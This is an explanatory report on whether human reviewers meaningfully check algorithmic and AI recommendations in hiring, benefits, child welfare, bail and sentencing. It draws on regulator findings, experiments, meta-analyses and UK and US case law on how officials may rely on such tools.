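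The employers generally told the ICO that hiring managers had to look at the scores and choose candidates themselves. But the regulator often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to review the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. Employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too much on scores when there were many applications. The regulator found the conflict between efficiency and human review most noticeable in rejections. This is unsurprising, since most of the time an employer saves comes from not reading the applications it rejects.

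The study is strong evidence about procedures but much weaker evidence about effects. The ICO did not examine outcomes or report cases of harm, and it did not test what managers would have decided without the scores. Survey results are mixed. The ICO cites a survey by the background-checking company Zinc, in which 37% of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel professionals said they automated rejections entirely. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites government research in which 84% of organisations that had adopted AI said they checked its output, and 67% reported significant checking. The second survey covers all uses of AI, and both rely on self-reports.

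An employer can truthfully report that a manager carefully checks a hiring tool's recommendations, even if no one reviews most of the applicants. Suppose the tool recommends 300 of 1,000 applicants for interview and hides the other 700 from the manager. If the manager reads the 300 applications and rejects 90, the override rate is 30% for the recommended applicants, 9% for all applicants, and zero for the 700 who were hidden.

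Sorting applications by risk can affect the outcome even when an official sees every file. The UK Home Office sorted visa applications with a streaming tool until 2020, and applicants of certain nationalities faced more refusals. Their applications may have been weaker, or officers may have found more faults because they examined higher-risk applications more closely. Officers may also have read an ambiguous bank statement less generously once they knew the rating.

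The refusal figures alone can't separate these explanations. The Home Office could have learned more by placing a random sample of low-risk applications in the high-risk stream without telling the officers. If officers had refused more of that sample than of other low-risk applications, this would have shown that the stream itself affected decisions. Such an effect can reinforce itself if an agency later treats refusals as evidence that a nationality is risky.

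### Summaries and draft letters

Language models can affect a decision without recommending anything. Suppose a model summarizes a 60-page disability benefit claim in one page and leaves out an important doctor's note. If a reviewer reads only the summary and refuses the claim, the office can't detect the model's influence from an override rate, because the reviewer had no recommendation to override.

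Links from the summary to the original pages would help the reviewer check what the summary contains, but wouldn't help much with what it leaves out. The office could instead give a random sample of full files to reviewers who haven't seen the summaries, allow them the 40 minutes, and compare the refusal rates. If these reviewers refuse fewer claims, the office still won't know whether the summaries were misleading or the reviewers noticed more because they spent longer reading. Either way, it would know that the change to summaries had caused some people to lose their benefits.

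A draft letter works like a default. If the model drafts a refusal, the reviewer can read and send it in two minutes, while an approval might take 15 minutes to write. The draft also supplies reasons, so the claimant may receive a fluent explanation that the reviewer never thought of and only half agrees with. Counting how often reviewers edit the drafts is a poor test of their independence, because a reviewer might correct the wording of 80% of the letters without changing any of the results.

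It would be better for the reviewer to record a decision and a brief reason before asking the model for a letter that explains it. The reviewer still saves the time it takes to write the letter, but has to study the claim before seeing any draft, so the office loses some of the speed it probably bought the model for. The studies of Polish job centres and Kentucky's courts are only indirect evidence about drafted text, because they concern profiles and risk ratings.

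### Steps that follow automatically

An output can take effect while a person is still considering it. Suppose a fraud flag suspends someone's benefit until an officer reviews the case, which takes six weeks on average. The officer clears 60 of every 100 people flagged. All 100 lose the benefit for an average of six weeks, and some of the 60 may fall behind on their rent, even though a 60% override rate suggests that the officer is firmly in control. The office should therefore count the suspensions as outcomes, along with the final decisions.

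The flag can also stay in the database after the officer clears the claimant, and another program may read it the next year and select the same person again. To correct the mistake, the officer would have to remove the flag from every system that received it, and may not know which ones did.

Automatic steps can also help people. Between 2013 and 2017, Kentucky ran a programme called Administrative Release that let some eligible defendants leave jail automatically, without a judge first making a bail decision. Albright (2025), a separate paper on the programme, contrasts it with reforms that leave more to the judge. A state that wants more people released can advise its judges or take part of the decision away from them, and the second option doesn't depend on judges accepting advice.

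### Where staff resisted

The best-documented case of staff resisting a faulty tool comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Since August 2016, workers on its child welfare hotline have used a score from 1 to 20 to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home reached 18, the screen labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

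A technical fault fed some wrong data into the tool, so workers sometimes saw a miscalculated score. Because the county disclosed the fault, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova could study how workers had responded (*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020). Their data cover 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017 on which workers had a real choice.

The tool clearly changed many of the workers' decisions about which reports to investigate, although the total stayed stable, as in the example of the benefits office. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the tool arrived. But among reports that the correct calculation would have given the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

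But the workers did not follow the tool blindly. They investigated 66% of the cases that the screen labelled mandatory, and 57% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. They did better when the score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the others. The social workers who then visited the families offered services to more than half of those in the first group and only 15% in the second. This suggests that the hotline workers had good reasons for their choices.

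The evidence about scores that were too high is less encouraging. Workers investigated more than half of the families wrongly given the mandatory label, and nobody knows how many of those they would have investigated without it. Most of the errors were also small. The correct score was only a prediction too, so a worker who departed from it was not necessarily wrong.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the workers' resistance, based partly on conversations with county staff. The workers could hear the call and open the original records, including some of the data the tool had misread. They had also done the job before the tool existed. The tool showed only a number, without an explanation. An explanation might have helped them find the fault, but it might also have persuaded them not to look at the records. The researchers could not test these reasons separately. Limited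 resources may also have helped, because the county could not investigate everyone with a high score and its workers had to keep choosing.

Polish caseworkers were in a weaker position, because the program hid its formula from them and they had to justify any change. Kentucky judges had more authority than either group, and could depart from the recommendation by saying a few words over the phone, such as "flight risk". According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the median judge overruled the recommendation about two-thirds of the time. The release rate for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants rose by four percentage points, from 63% to 67%, but would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendation.

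These figures are compatible with Albright's finding that the recommendation had a large effect. Judges had required money in most cases before the reform, so they could become considerably more lenient and still reject most of the recommendations. The number of people released also rose less than the number who did not have to pay, presumably because some defendants would have paid and been released anyway.

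The effect also faded. The Intercept (2020) reports that release without money bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the reform, but more than half of this increase had disappeared by early 2016. Megan Stevenson, the law professor whose 2018 study produced these figures, said judges were "going back to their prior ways". An agency that measures a tool's influence only in the first few months could therefore get a misleading result.

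An earlier study of Kentucky by Albright, which De-Arteaga and colleagues discuss, found that judges overrode the tool's lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Judges in whiter counties also followed the recommendations more closely. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes that the tool, which the state had adopted to reform bail, increased racial disparities in release. An override rate of two-thirds shows that the judges were free to disagree, but an agency also needs to know which defendants the overrides affected.

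In the German lending study, the lenders allowed staff to disagree with the automated systems. The systems show a green light for approval and a red one for rejection. A yellow light means the result is uncertain, and a risk analyst then reviews the application with considerable freedom to decide. Staff can also bypass the system if a customer doesn't fit its categories. One adviser described a man who had taken a severance payment ten months before his pension began. The payment would easily cover the gap, but the system recorded him as having no income. Another interviewee remembered a colleague who had manually processed a home loan for parents on parental leave.

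Letting staff depart from the system can also harm customers. An adviser reported that colleagues sometimes turned down a business because another company in the same sector had once defaulted. A lender that gives staff this freedom should therefore check their refusals as carefully as the system's.

The skills people need to resist a tool's advice may not last. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers who join after a tool arrives will be as good at spotting its errors as those who learned the job without it. An organisation could hide the tool's output in some of each reviewer's cases every week. This would keep reviewers in practice and provide the comparison needed to work out how many outcomes the tool changes.

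## What experiments show about people reviewing machine advice

An organisation can measure how many outcomes a tool changes by hiding the tool's output in some cases, but it may still not know whether the changes are improvements. Researchers can find out by running experiments on cases where they already know the right answer. This lets them test an assumption behind most laws on automated decisions, that a person who reviews a tool's output will catch its mistakes.

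A reviewer can defer to a tool too much, disagree with it in the wrong cases, or make the final result worse, and these are separate problems. Suppose a tool makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 80 are right. One reviewer rejects 20 at random. On average this corrects four mistakes but overturns 16 correct recommendations, so accuracy falls from 80% to 68%, even though the reviewer disagrees as often as the tool is wrong. Another reviewer rejects only five, all of them mistaken. This reviewer defers too much, letting 15 mistakes through, but still raises accuracy to 85%.

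### Early experiments with risk scores

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, asked 554 people recruited online to estimate the risk that a defendant, if released before trial, would miss court or be arrested again. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real defendants whose later conduct the researchers knew. Some participants also saw a tool's estimate. The score for each prediction was 1 minus the squared error, so an estimate of 30% scored 0.91 if the defendant did neither and 0.51 otherwise.

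The tool's advice improved participants' predictions, but their predictions were still worse than the tool's. Participants without the tool averaged 0.756 and those with it averaged 0.786, while the tool alone would have scored 0.807. The false alarm rate was 17.7% for participants without the tool, 14.8% for those with it and 10.1% for the tool alone.

Participants gave the tool's estimate an average weight of about 61%, more than they gave their own judgement. The ten people who said they had followed the tool completely had the highest average score, so if accuracy is all that matters, most participants deferred too little. They were also poor judges of when to disagree. The more confident they were, the worse they did, and their ratings of the tool's accuracy were unrelated to how accurate it had been.

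Participants' disagreements with the tool also differed by race. They raised its estimate for 30% of Black defendants and 22% of white defendants, and lowered it for 29% and 37% respectively. Green and Chen traced these changes to facts such as prior convictions, which were more common among the Black defendants. The tool's estimates already reflected convictions, so participants were in effect counting them twice.

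Machine advice can make people's predictions more accurate without improving their decisions. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, had 2,140 lay participants decide on pretrial detention or on government loans for home improvements. Seeing a risk score made their predictions more accurate, but it also changed how much risk they would accept, which a test of accuracy alone would not have shown. In the loan task they became more cautious at every level of perceived risk, which reduced government aid by 8.3%. In the pretrial task the change increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%.

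Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) asked whether people follow an algorithm more readily than a human expert who gives the same advice. They found no sign of this in three experiments in the Netherlands. In one experiment, participants were more likely to accept advice that matched a stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The 1,345 civil servants in the last experiment did not show this pattern. But they took part shortly after a national scandal over childcare benefits, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, so they may have been unusually alert to the problem.

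*Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a literature review for the French regulator CNIL, describes an experiment in which doctors received advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a person. The more expert doctors rated the advice lower if they thought an AI had produced it. Yet good advice improved their diagnoses and bad advice harmed them, whatever the label. In another experiment, clinicians choosing treatments for fictitious psychiatric patients did about equally well with and without a tool, and worse than the tool alone. When the tool was wrong, those who saw its recommendation did worse than those who didn't. Automation bias may therefore be partly a general difficulty in resisting bad advice, which an employer would not solve by telling staff to be wary of machines.

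### Whether people and AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

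People working with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The shortfall was slightly larger on tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). Results also depended on which was better alone. The combination did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54), but beat both when people were better (g = 0.46).

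Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. They cite an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which the AI was 73% accurate at two tasks. People correctly identified 55% of fake hotel reviews alone and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. When classifying birds, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI.

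The comparison with "the better of the two" is demanding because the researchers identified the winner afterwards, whereas an employer must choose a process before knowing who will do better. Luck also slightly inflates the winner's measured score. Neither point is enough to explain the large gap in experiments where the AI was better.

For a newer analysis in *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read studies of generative AI, including language models. The October release included 420 papers. People with generative AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects, because most experiments did not test the AI alone.

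The new data give less support to the most encouraging finding from 2024. People working with AI did much better than people alone where the AI was stronger, but not where people were stronger. It isn't clear whether the difference from 2024 reflects newer AI systems, different tasks or errors by the agents, whose work the researchers checked on only 30 papers at each stage. The overall result is more secure, because it matches the earlier analysis, which used almost entirely different experiments.

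### Recruiters and bankers with a discriminatory tool

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested professionals in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025). First, 528 members of the public acted as applicants. They added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They also received a loan of 100 units, which grew to 300, and chose how much to give back.

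The researchers then trained tools to predict who would do well. The "generic" tools used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score. The "fair" tools left out gender and nationality. 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy each chose between 12 pairs of applicants. About a third had a generic tool, a third a fair one and a third none. The professionals earned more if an applicant they chose completed more sums or repaid more of the loan.

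The professionals didn't defer much to the tools. Even when a tool's recommendation most strongly favored one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They followed the fair tools no more often than the generic ones, although the researchers had told them that relying on a generic tool might lead them to discriminate. The table compares their results with those of Green and Chen and of Cabrera and colleagues.

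| Task and measure | People alone | People with the tool | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial risk (score out of 1) | 0.756 | 0.786 | 0.807 |
| Fake hotel reviews (accuracy) | 55% | 69% | 73% |
| Bird images (accuracy) | 81% | 90% | 73% |
| Lending, generic tool (units repaid) | 109.1 | 109.8 | 119.8 |
| Lending, fair tool (units repaid) | 109.1 | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Hiring, generic tool (sums completed) | 59.1 | 59.9 | 64.8 |
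| Hiring, fair tool (sums completed) | 59.1 | 59.9 | 61.2 |

The professionals did no better with a tool than without one, and their unaided choices were no better than picking applicants at random. The tools might have a smaller advantage with new people, because the researchers trained them on the same 528 applicants and did not test them on a separate group.

Although the professionals often ignored the tools, the advice still affected whom they chose. Without a tool, they favoured women and Germans. The fair tools removed the preference for women but not the one for Germans. The generic tools, which favoured men and Germans, led them to choose fewer Italians. The researchers' accounts differ on how the generic tools affected gender bias. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, their conference paper, reports that the tools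 turned a bias against men into one against women, while a section of the full report says they only reduced the bias against men. On either account, the generic tools shifted the professionals' choices towards men. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission team behind the study, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

The experiment only weakly supports the idea that people use a tool selectively to confirm their prejudices. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people followed the generic tools more often when the tools' preferences matched their own. But the professionals' stated preferences affected their choices about as much without a tool as with one. A fair tool can therefore leave a reviewer's prejudice unchanged.

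The professionals also had little insight into their own behaviour. They rated the generic and fair tools as equally fair, and those who said they had relied on a tool were no more likely to have followed it. This is a good reason to distrust surveys in which employers report that their staff carefully check AI output. Green and Chen's participants had a better idea of how much the tool had influenced them, so self-reports may not always be this unreliable.

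### Biased hiring advice from a simulated language model

Reviewers in a hiring experiment at the University of Washington were much more compliant. According to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants chose three of five candidates to interview. Four were equally qualified, and names and affiliations such as "Asian Student Union Treasurer" signalled their race. Participants first chose without advice, and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased recommendations. The researchers simulated the recommendations to control how biased they were, and based the levels of bias on their earlier study of three widely used AI systems. The participants' choices mirrored the bias in the recommendations.

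The results may differ from those of the Commission's experiment because the candidates were different. The recruiters and bankers saw applicants with different incomes, ages and interview scores, and many had firm views about which of these mattered. Participants in the Washington experiment had no obvious reason to prefer one qualified candidate to another, so accepting the advice was a sensible way to choose between them.

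Anyone who relies on reviewers to prevent discrimination faces a serious problem, because some biases show only across many cases. If a tool recommends the white candidate in 90 of 100 near ties, a careful recruiter might accept every recommendation without noticing the pattern. A hidden penalty for career breaks could go unnoticed in the same way.

### Trials of remedies

A useful remedy would make people reject more of a tool's mistakes without making them reject more of its good advice, but many remedies might change only how often people follow the tool.

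A reviewer who records a decision before seeing the output has formed an independent view. This could help. Barot thinks the advice in the experiment with doctors may have influenced them partly because they had no chance to make up their minds beforehand. In Green and Chen's 2019 experiment, 58 participants said they had made their own judgement before considering the tool, and 79 said they had started from its estimate, but both groups averaged 0.79. This gives no sign that deciding first improves accuracy, though the evidence is weak because participants chose their own methods. Having reviewers record a decision first may still be worthwhile, because it shows their employer what they would have decided without the tool.

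Across the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis, telling people how confident the AI was made no significant difference. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people struggled to interpret such information and sometimes made worse decisions because of it. Reviewers who see "62% confident" must also work out what to do about the remaining uncertainty.

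The evidence on explanations looks contradictory. They made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis, but in the 2026 one, people improved more on their unaided performance when the AI gave explanations. Sargeant and colleagues report from earlier research that explanations make people more likely to accept advice, whether or not it is correct. This could explain the larger improvement, because if the AI is usually better than the person, accepting its advice more often improves the average result, even if the person has become no better at spotting mistakes.

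Feedback on the right answer may help people use machine advice better. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten included such feedback. Where people received explanations without feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). Where people received both, the combination tended to do better (g = 0.30), although the plausible range was −0.18 to 0.48. None of the experiments randomly varied feedback, so other differences between them might explain the result. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine report that participants in their experiment did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even with explanations and several rounds of experience.

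Feedback is hard to provide at work. Green and Chen (2019) included it among the remedies in another experiment, but they acknowledge that courts and lenders would not have immediate results to show their staff. For a benefits office, the closest practical equivalent would probably be training reviewers on old claims with known answers.

Other kinds of training have had mixed effects. In the Washington experiment, bias fell by 13% when participants first took an implicit association test, which is meant to reveal unconscious preferences. In the Commission's experiment, people given a simple warning that a tool might discriminate still followed it no less than a fair one. The psychiatric clinicians who knew more about machine learning systems followed the recommendations less often, whether or not the advice was right. A training course that made people defer less in this way might wrongly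 look like a success, even though it hadn't improved their judgement.

**Slowing down on uncertain cases.** Sargeant and colleagues compare two ways of directing a reviewer's attention to cases where the tool's prediction is uncertain: withholding the prediction, or showing it with a yellow warning flag. They measure uncertainty with entropy, which for a yes-or-no prediction with probability *p* is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*). Entropy is 0 when the predicted probability is 0% or 100%, and 1 when it is 50%. A threshold of 0.9 would flag every prediction between about 32% and 68%.

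Flags may fall more often on some groups than others. A lender's tool is likely to be less certain about people from groups that are rare in its data, so these applicants could face longer waits and more variable decisions. Sargeant and colleagues argue that under UK equality law a flag is easier to defend than withholding the prediction, because the reviewer loses no information. Their analysis is legal and conceptual, and they are unsure whether the flag improves decisions. The flag also can't help with mistakes the tool makes with high confidence. If a tool misreads a payslip and gives the applicant a 95% chance of default, the case gets no flag.

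### How far the results apply to professionals

Most of these experiments involved laypeople with little at stake. In Green and Chen's first experiment, a perfect prediction earned eight cents, and bad predictions did not send anyone to jail. Green and Chen argue that such results can still be informative, because judges and financial professionals show many of the same biases as laypeople, and because earlier online experiments matched judges' actual use of risk scores. But they acknowledge that professionals differ from laypeople in their knowledge and sense of identity.

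Comparisons between the two groups are inconclusive. The type of participant made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis, but in the 2026 one, people recruited from online work platforms gained less from AI than others did. Meyer (2024), in *Doing AI*, cites research in which less knowledgeable users with a tool did worse than full automation would have, while experts gained little from the tool. Professionals can also be given tasks outside their expertise, as when recruiters, who are experienced in reading CVs, have to guess how fast a stranger can add numbers.

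The low stakes in experiments probably distort how much people defer to advice more than how well they spot its errors. A judge who fears blame for a release, or a caseworker who must justify every disagreement, has reasons to follow or reject advice that an online participant doesn't have. Experiments with small cash bonuses can't show how often such people will override a tool. But if people can't tell good advice from bad without these pressures, there is little reason to expect them to do better when they face blame and a heavy caseload.

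The information participants receive matters more than either point. The Commission's researchers deliberately gave the tools only facts the professionals could also see, and Green and Chen's participants saw little the tool had not used. This makes the comparison fair but removes one of the main reasons for human review, which is that a person may know something the tool does not, as the child welfare workers in Allegheny County often did. The results therefore apply mainly to a reviewer who sees only the score and the data behind it, and much less to one who can telephone the applicant.

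Trials in courts can avoid some of these limits. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) analyses a trial in which researchers randomly provided risk scores to a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Triage Score* (2026) draws on another court trial, in Utah. But in the Wisconsin trial the tool did not decide any cases alone, so the researchers had to estimate how well it would have done by itself.

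### When the tool is more accurate than its reviewer

Suppose a tool is right in 90% of yes-or-no cases and its reviewer, working alone, is right in 80%. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree in 26 of every 100 cases. The tool will be right in 18 of those and the reviewer in 8. A reviewer who overrules the tool at every disagreement therefore cuts accuracy from 90% to 80%. To improve on the tool, the reviewer needs some way to recognise those 8 cases beyond simply disagreeing with it.

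Such a reason could be a fact that the tool lacked or got wrong. If the reviewer checks the original documents, corrects five of the tool's ten mistakes and changes nothing else, accuracy rises to 95%. In the 2026 meta-analysis, giving people and AI different parts of a task was also correlated with better results, though it may not have caused them. Only three experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis divided the work in advance, and their average gain was too uncertain to count as evidence.

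Greater accuracy alone doesn't mean that an employer should always follow a tool. In the Commission's experiment, the generic tools picked better applicants than the fair ones, partly by using gender and nationality. A recruiter who always followed the generic tool would have earned more but also discriminated more. Employers should correct this discrimination in the tool itself, since the experiment gives little reason to expect reviewers to do so. Greater accuracy also doesn't answer the argument from respect for a human decision.

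Legal tests of meaningful involvement require a reviewer who has the authority to change any result, but the evidence suggests that a reviewer who is less accurate than the machine will often do harm by using that authority freely. An employer could meet the tests and reduce this harm by leaving the authority intact and giving reviewers clear guidance on when to use it, for example when a document contradicts the data or the applicant supplies new information. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed after the experiment asked for this kind of guidance.

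## Whether an official may rely on a machine's recommendation

A company can usually give a tool's output as much weight as it likes, as long as it obeys laws such as those on data protection and discrimination. A public official has less freedom, because an official's power over people normally comes from a statute. The statute gives the power to a named office-holder, such as a minister, a council or a tax commissioner, and often states what that office-holder must consider. If someone else effectively makes the decision, or the office-holder makes it in the wrong way, a court can set it aside even if the result was reasonable.

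These limits apply to decision aids as well as to automated decisions. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that many AI systems only make recommendations and so fall outside the data protection rules on automated decisions. A public authority that uses such a system must still show that its official exercised the statutory power properly.

### Five limits on an official's power

The first limit is that an official may not be allowed to delegate the decision. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed the Irish politician Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from detention in the 1970s. The law gave the Secretary of State the power to order his detention, but a junior minister had made the order, and nobody could show that the Secretary of State had considered it personally. Courts usually let civil servants act in a minister's name because the minister answers for them. It is uncertain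 whether the same reasoning covers software.

The other limits concern how the official decides. Suppose a statute lets a benefits officer pay anyone in "severe need", and a tool scores each claim from 0 to 100 using the claimant's income and savings.

| Limit | What the officer may do | What would probably be unlawful |
|---|---|---|
| No unauthorised delegation | Read the score, then decide the claim | Sign every refusal that the tool recommends without considering the claim |
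| No rigid rule in place of judgement | Treat a score below 60 as a reason to doubt the claim | Refuse everyone below 60, whatever their circumstances |
| Relevant facts considered | Weigh the score with a doctor's letter | Ignore the letter because the tool has no field for it |
| Adequate inquiry | Check an income figure that the claimant disputes | Refuse the claim on that figure without checking it |
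| Reasons given | Explain why the need is not severe | Write only that the system gave the claim a low score |

English law imposes no general duty to give reasons, but particular statutes often require them. Counsel's *Good decision making* notes that benefits claimants are entitled to a written explanation of any decision they can appeal.

None of these limits requires officers to disagree with a tool at any particular rate, so an officer who considers every claim properly may lawfully follow every recommendation. It is difficult for a claimant to prove that the officer did not consider the claim. In English courts, a public authority must be open about how it reached a decision that someone challenges, and Cornerstone Barristers' *Decision making machines* (2026) lists an "AI duty of candour" among the likely short-term effects of AI on public lawyers' work. But that duty helps only claimants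 who already know enough to start a case.

### Loomis and the risk score that was only one factor

Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied involvement but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report that included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates the risk of reoffending from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three scales. The report warned that the scores were not meant to determine whether an offender goes to prison or for how long. The judge still mentioned them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when ruling out probation. The two sentences totaled 11 years, six of them in confinement.

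Loomis argued that using the score had violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure. He objected that he couldn't check the score's accuracy because the company that made COMPAS kept its formula secret, that the tool predicted the behaviour of groups rather than his own, and that it took gender into account. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin, in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), rejected all three arguments without a dissent. It reasoned that Loomis could at least check the 21 questions and answers in the COMPAS report about his history, and could argue that other facts made the score wrong.

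The court attached conditions for future cases. A judge may not use a risk score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. The score also may not be the determining factor in whether the offender can safely live under supervision in the community. The judge must explain other factors that independently support the sentence, and any report containing a COMPAS score must warn the judge that:

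- the company has not disclosed how the tool weighs its factors;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk;
- nobody has yet validated the tool for Wisconsin's population;
- its makers did not develop it for sentencing.

These conditions are hard to apply. The alternative to prison is often supervision in the community, so a judge who uses a score in deciding that supervision is unsafe is also using it in deciding on prison. Chief Justice Roggensack tried to clarify the rule in a separate opinion, writing that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. But if a judge finds the other factors evenly balanced and chooses the sentence because of a high score, the judge has considered the score along with everything else, as the rule allows, even though the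 sentence would have been different without it.

The court avoided this problem by concluding that the trial judge had given COMPAS "little or no weight", since the judge later said that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without the score. But a judge who has already seen a score is poorly placed to know whether it changed the sentence. As with the benefits office's reviewers, the only good test is to compare decisions made with and without the output. The case is also a limited precedent, because the court's conclusion leaves open what should happen when a secret score clearly did change a sentence.

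The written warnings are also a weak safeguard, since a similar warning had no apparent effect in the European Commission's hiring and lending experiment. *Criminal Law Recent Case* (2017), a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, points out that neither Loomis nor the court had learned how the score was calculated. Justice Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wanted judges to state the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She also criticised her court for refusing the company's offer to submit a brief, even though the justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers how COMPAS worked and received few answers.

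### Teachers who could not check their scores

A year later, teachers in Houston had more success challenging a secret score. The city's school district rated them partly on how their pupils' test results compared with a statistical model's predictions. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores and treated its formulas and code as trade secrets. Teachers could lose their jobs over low scores. The teachers' union sued, and its expert could not reproduce the scores from the information available.

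In May 2017 a federal judge ruled that the teachers could take their due process claim to trial. The district had admitted that the scores might contain mistakes, but said that correcting one teacher's score would mean paying to reanalyze the whole district, which might change every other teacher's score. The judge did not think the company had to reveal its secrets. If the teachers won, the district might instead have to stop dismissing people based on scores that nobody could check.

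The ruling did not decide whether the district had acted unlawfully, and the judge rejected the union's other main claims, including that the scores were too irrational to use at all. The two sides settled in October 2017, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on such scores while the scores remained unverified.

Both cases involved secret formulas, so secrecy alone doesn't explain the different results. The Wisconsin court believed the score had hardly affected the sentence, whereas the Houston scores could be a main reason for dismissal. It makes sense to demand more openness when more depends on a score, but defendants like Loomis would then have to show how much weight a score had before they could learn whether it deserved any weight.

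### The Tameside duty to inquire

Samiul Huq argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (2026) that in the UK, an official's failure to find out whether a tool works might itself make a decision unlawful. The argument rests on a 1976 dispute about schools in Tameside, near Manchester. (Aziz Huq, who wrote *A Right to a Human Decision*, is a different person.)

Tameside's council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensive schools, which do not select pupils by ability. After a local election, the new council decided to keep the grammar schools and had to choose their pupils before the school year began. Teachers threatened not to help with the selection. The Secretary of State thought the council could not select the pupils in time. Using a statutory power to direct councils that acted unreasonably, he ordered it to carry out the original plan.

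The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled against the minister. Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not established whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without the teachers.

Samiul Huq argues that if an AI recommendation materially influences a decision, a reasonable inquiry must cover the tool as well as the facts of the case. The authority should find out whether the tool is suitable and reliable. How much it must find out depends on the statute and on how heavily officials rely on the tool. In the benefits example, a tool tested only on people of working age might be unsuitable for pensioners. An officer who doesn't know that the tool wrongly scores one claim in five can't sensibly decide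 how much weight to give its scores.

The argument would help fill the gap that the UK GDPR's safeguards leave when a tool only advises. It also fits experiments on reviewers, which suggest that testing a tool before officials use it helps more than telling them to be careful. A caseworker with 40 claims a day can't run such a test, but the authority could test the tool once and share the results with every caseworker.

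The main obstacle to challenging an official's reliance on a machine's recommendation is that courts leave it primarily to the authority to decide what inquiries to make. The High Court explained this in 2014, in a case about where to rebury King Richard III. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had the information it needed. A council that relied on its supplier's summary of accuracy tests might therefore have acted lawfully, even though an independent test would have been wiser.

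Paul Craig, who wrote a standard textbook on administrative law, doubts that this test is strict enough for AI. He suggests that courts could review decisions more closely where AI threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq thinks the existing test can suffice, because an authority that depends heavily on a tool may act irrationally if it knows nothing about the tool's reliability. The Court of Appeal confirmed in 2019 that relevant information becomes more important as an official's discretion widens. In *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy*, Kumar-Banerjee (2026) describes a recent immigration detention case that did not involve AI but suggests that the duty to inquire is sometimes more demanding than lawyers had assumed.

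Judges could adopt Samiul Huq's version more easily, since they would not have to create a new standard. Craig's version would probably help claimants more, because the existing test requires them to show first that officials relied heavily on the tool, which is often the hardest thing to prove.

The article appeared on 2 December 2026, so courts have had no time to respond to it. An earlier case gives it some support. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used facial recognition unlawfully, partly because the force had not taken reasonable steps to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. The supplier had kept details of the training data confidential, but the court did not accept this as an excuse. That part of the ruling rested on a statutory duty to consider equality, so it might not help someone harmed by a tool that is equally unreliable for everyone.

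The argument could soon matter for asylum decisions. The Home Office has developed one AI tool that summarises asylum interviews and another that searches its policies. A *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), published by the Open Rights Group, a campaign organisation, concludes that no one has adequately assessed how these tools affect the quality of decisions or how far they discriminate. If a court accepted both that conclusion and Samiul Huq's argument, a refusal that depended heavily on an AI summary could be unlawful even though a caseworker made the decision.

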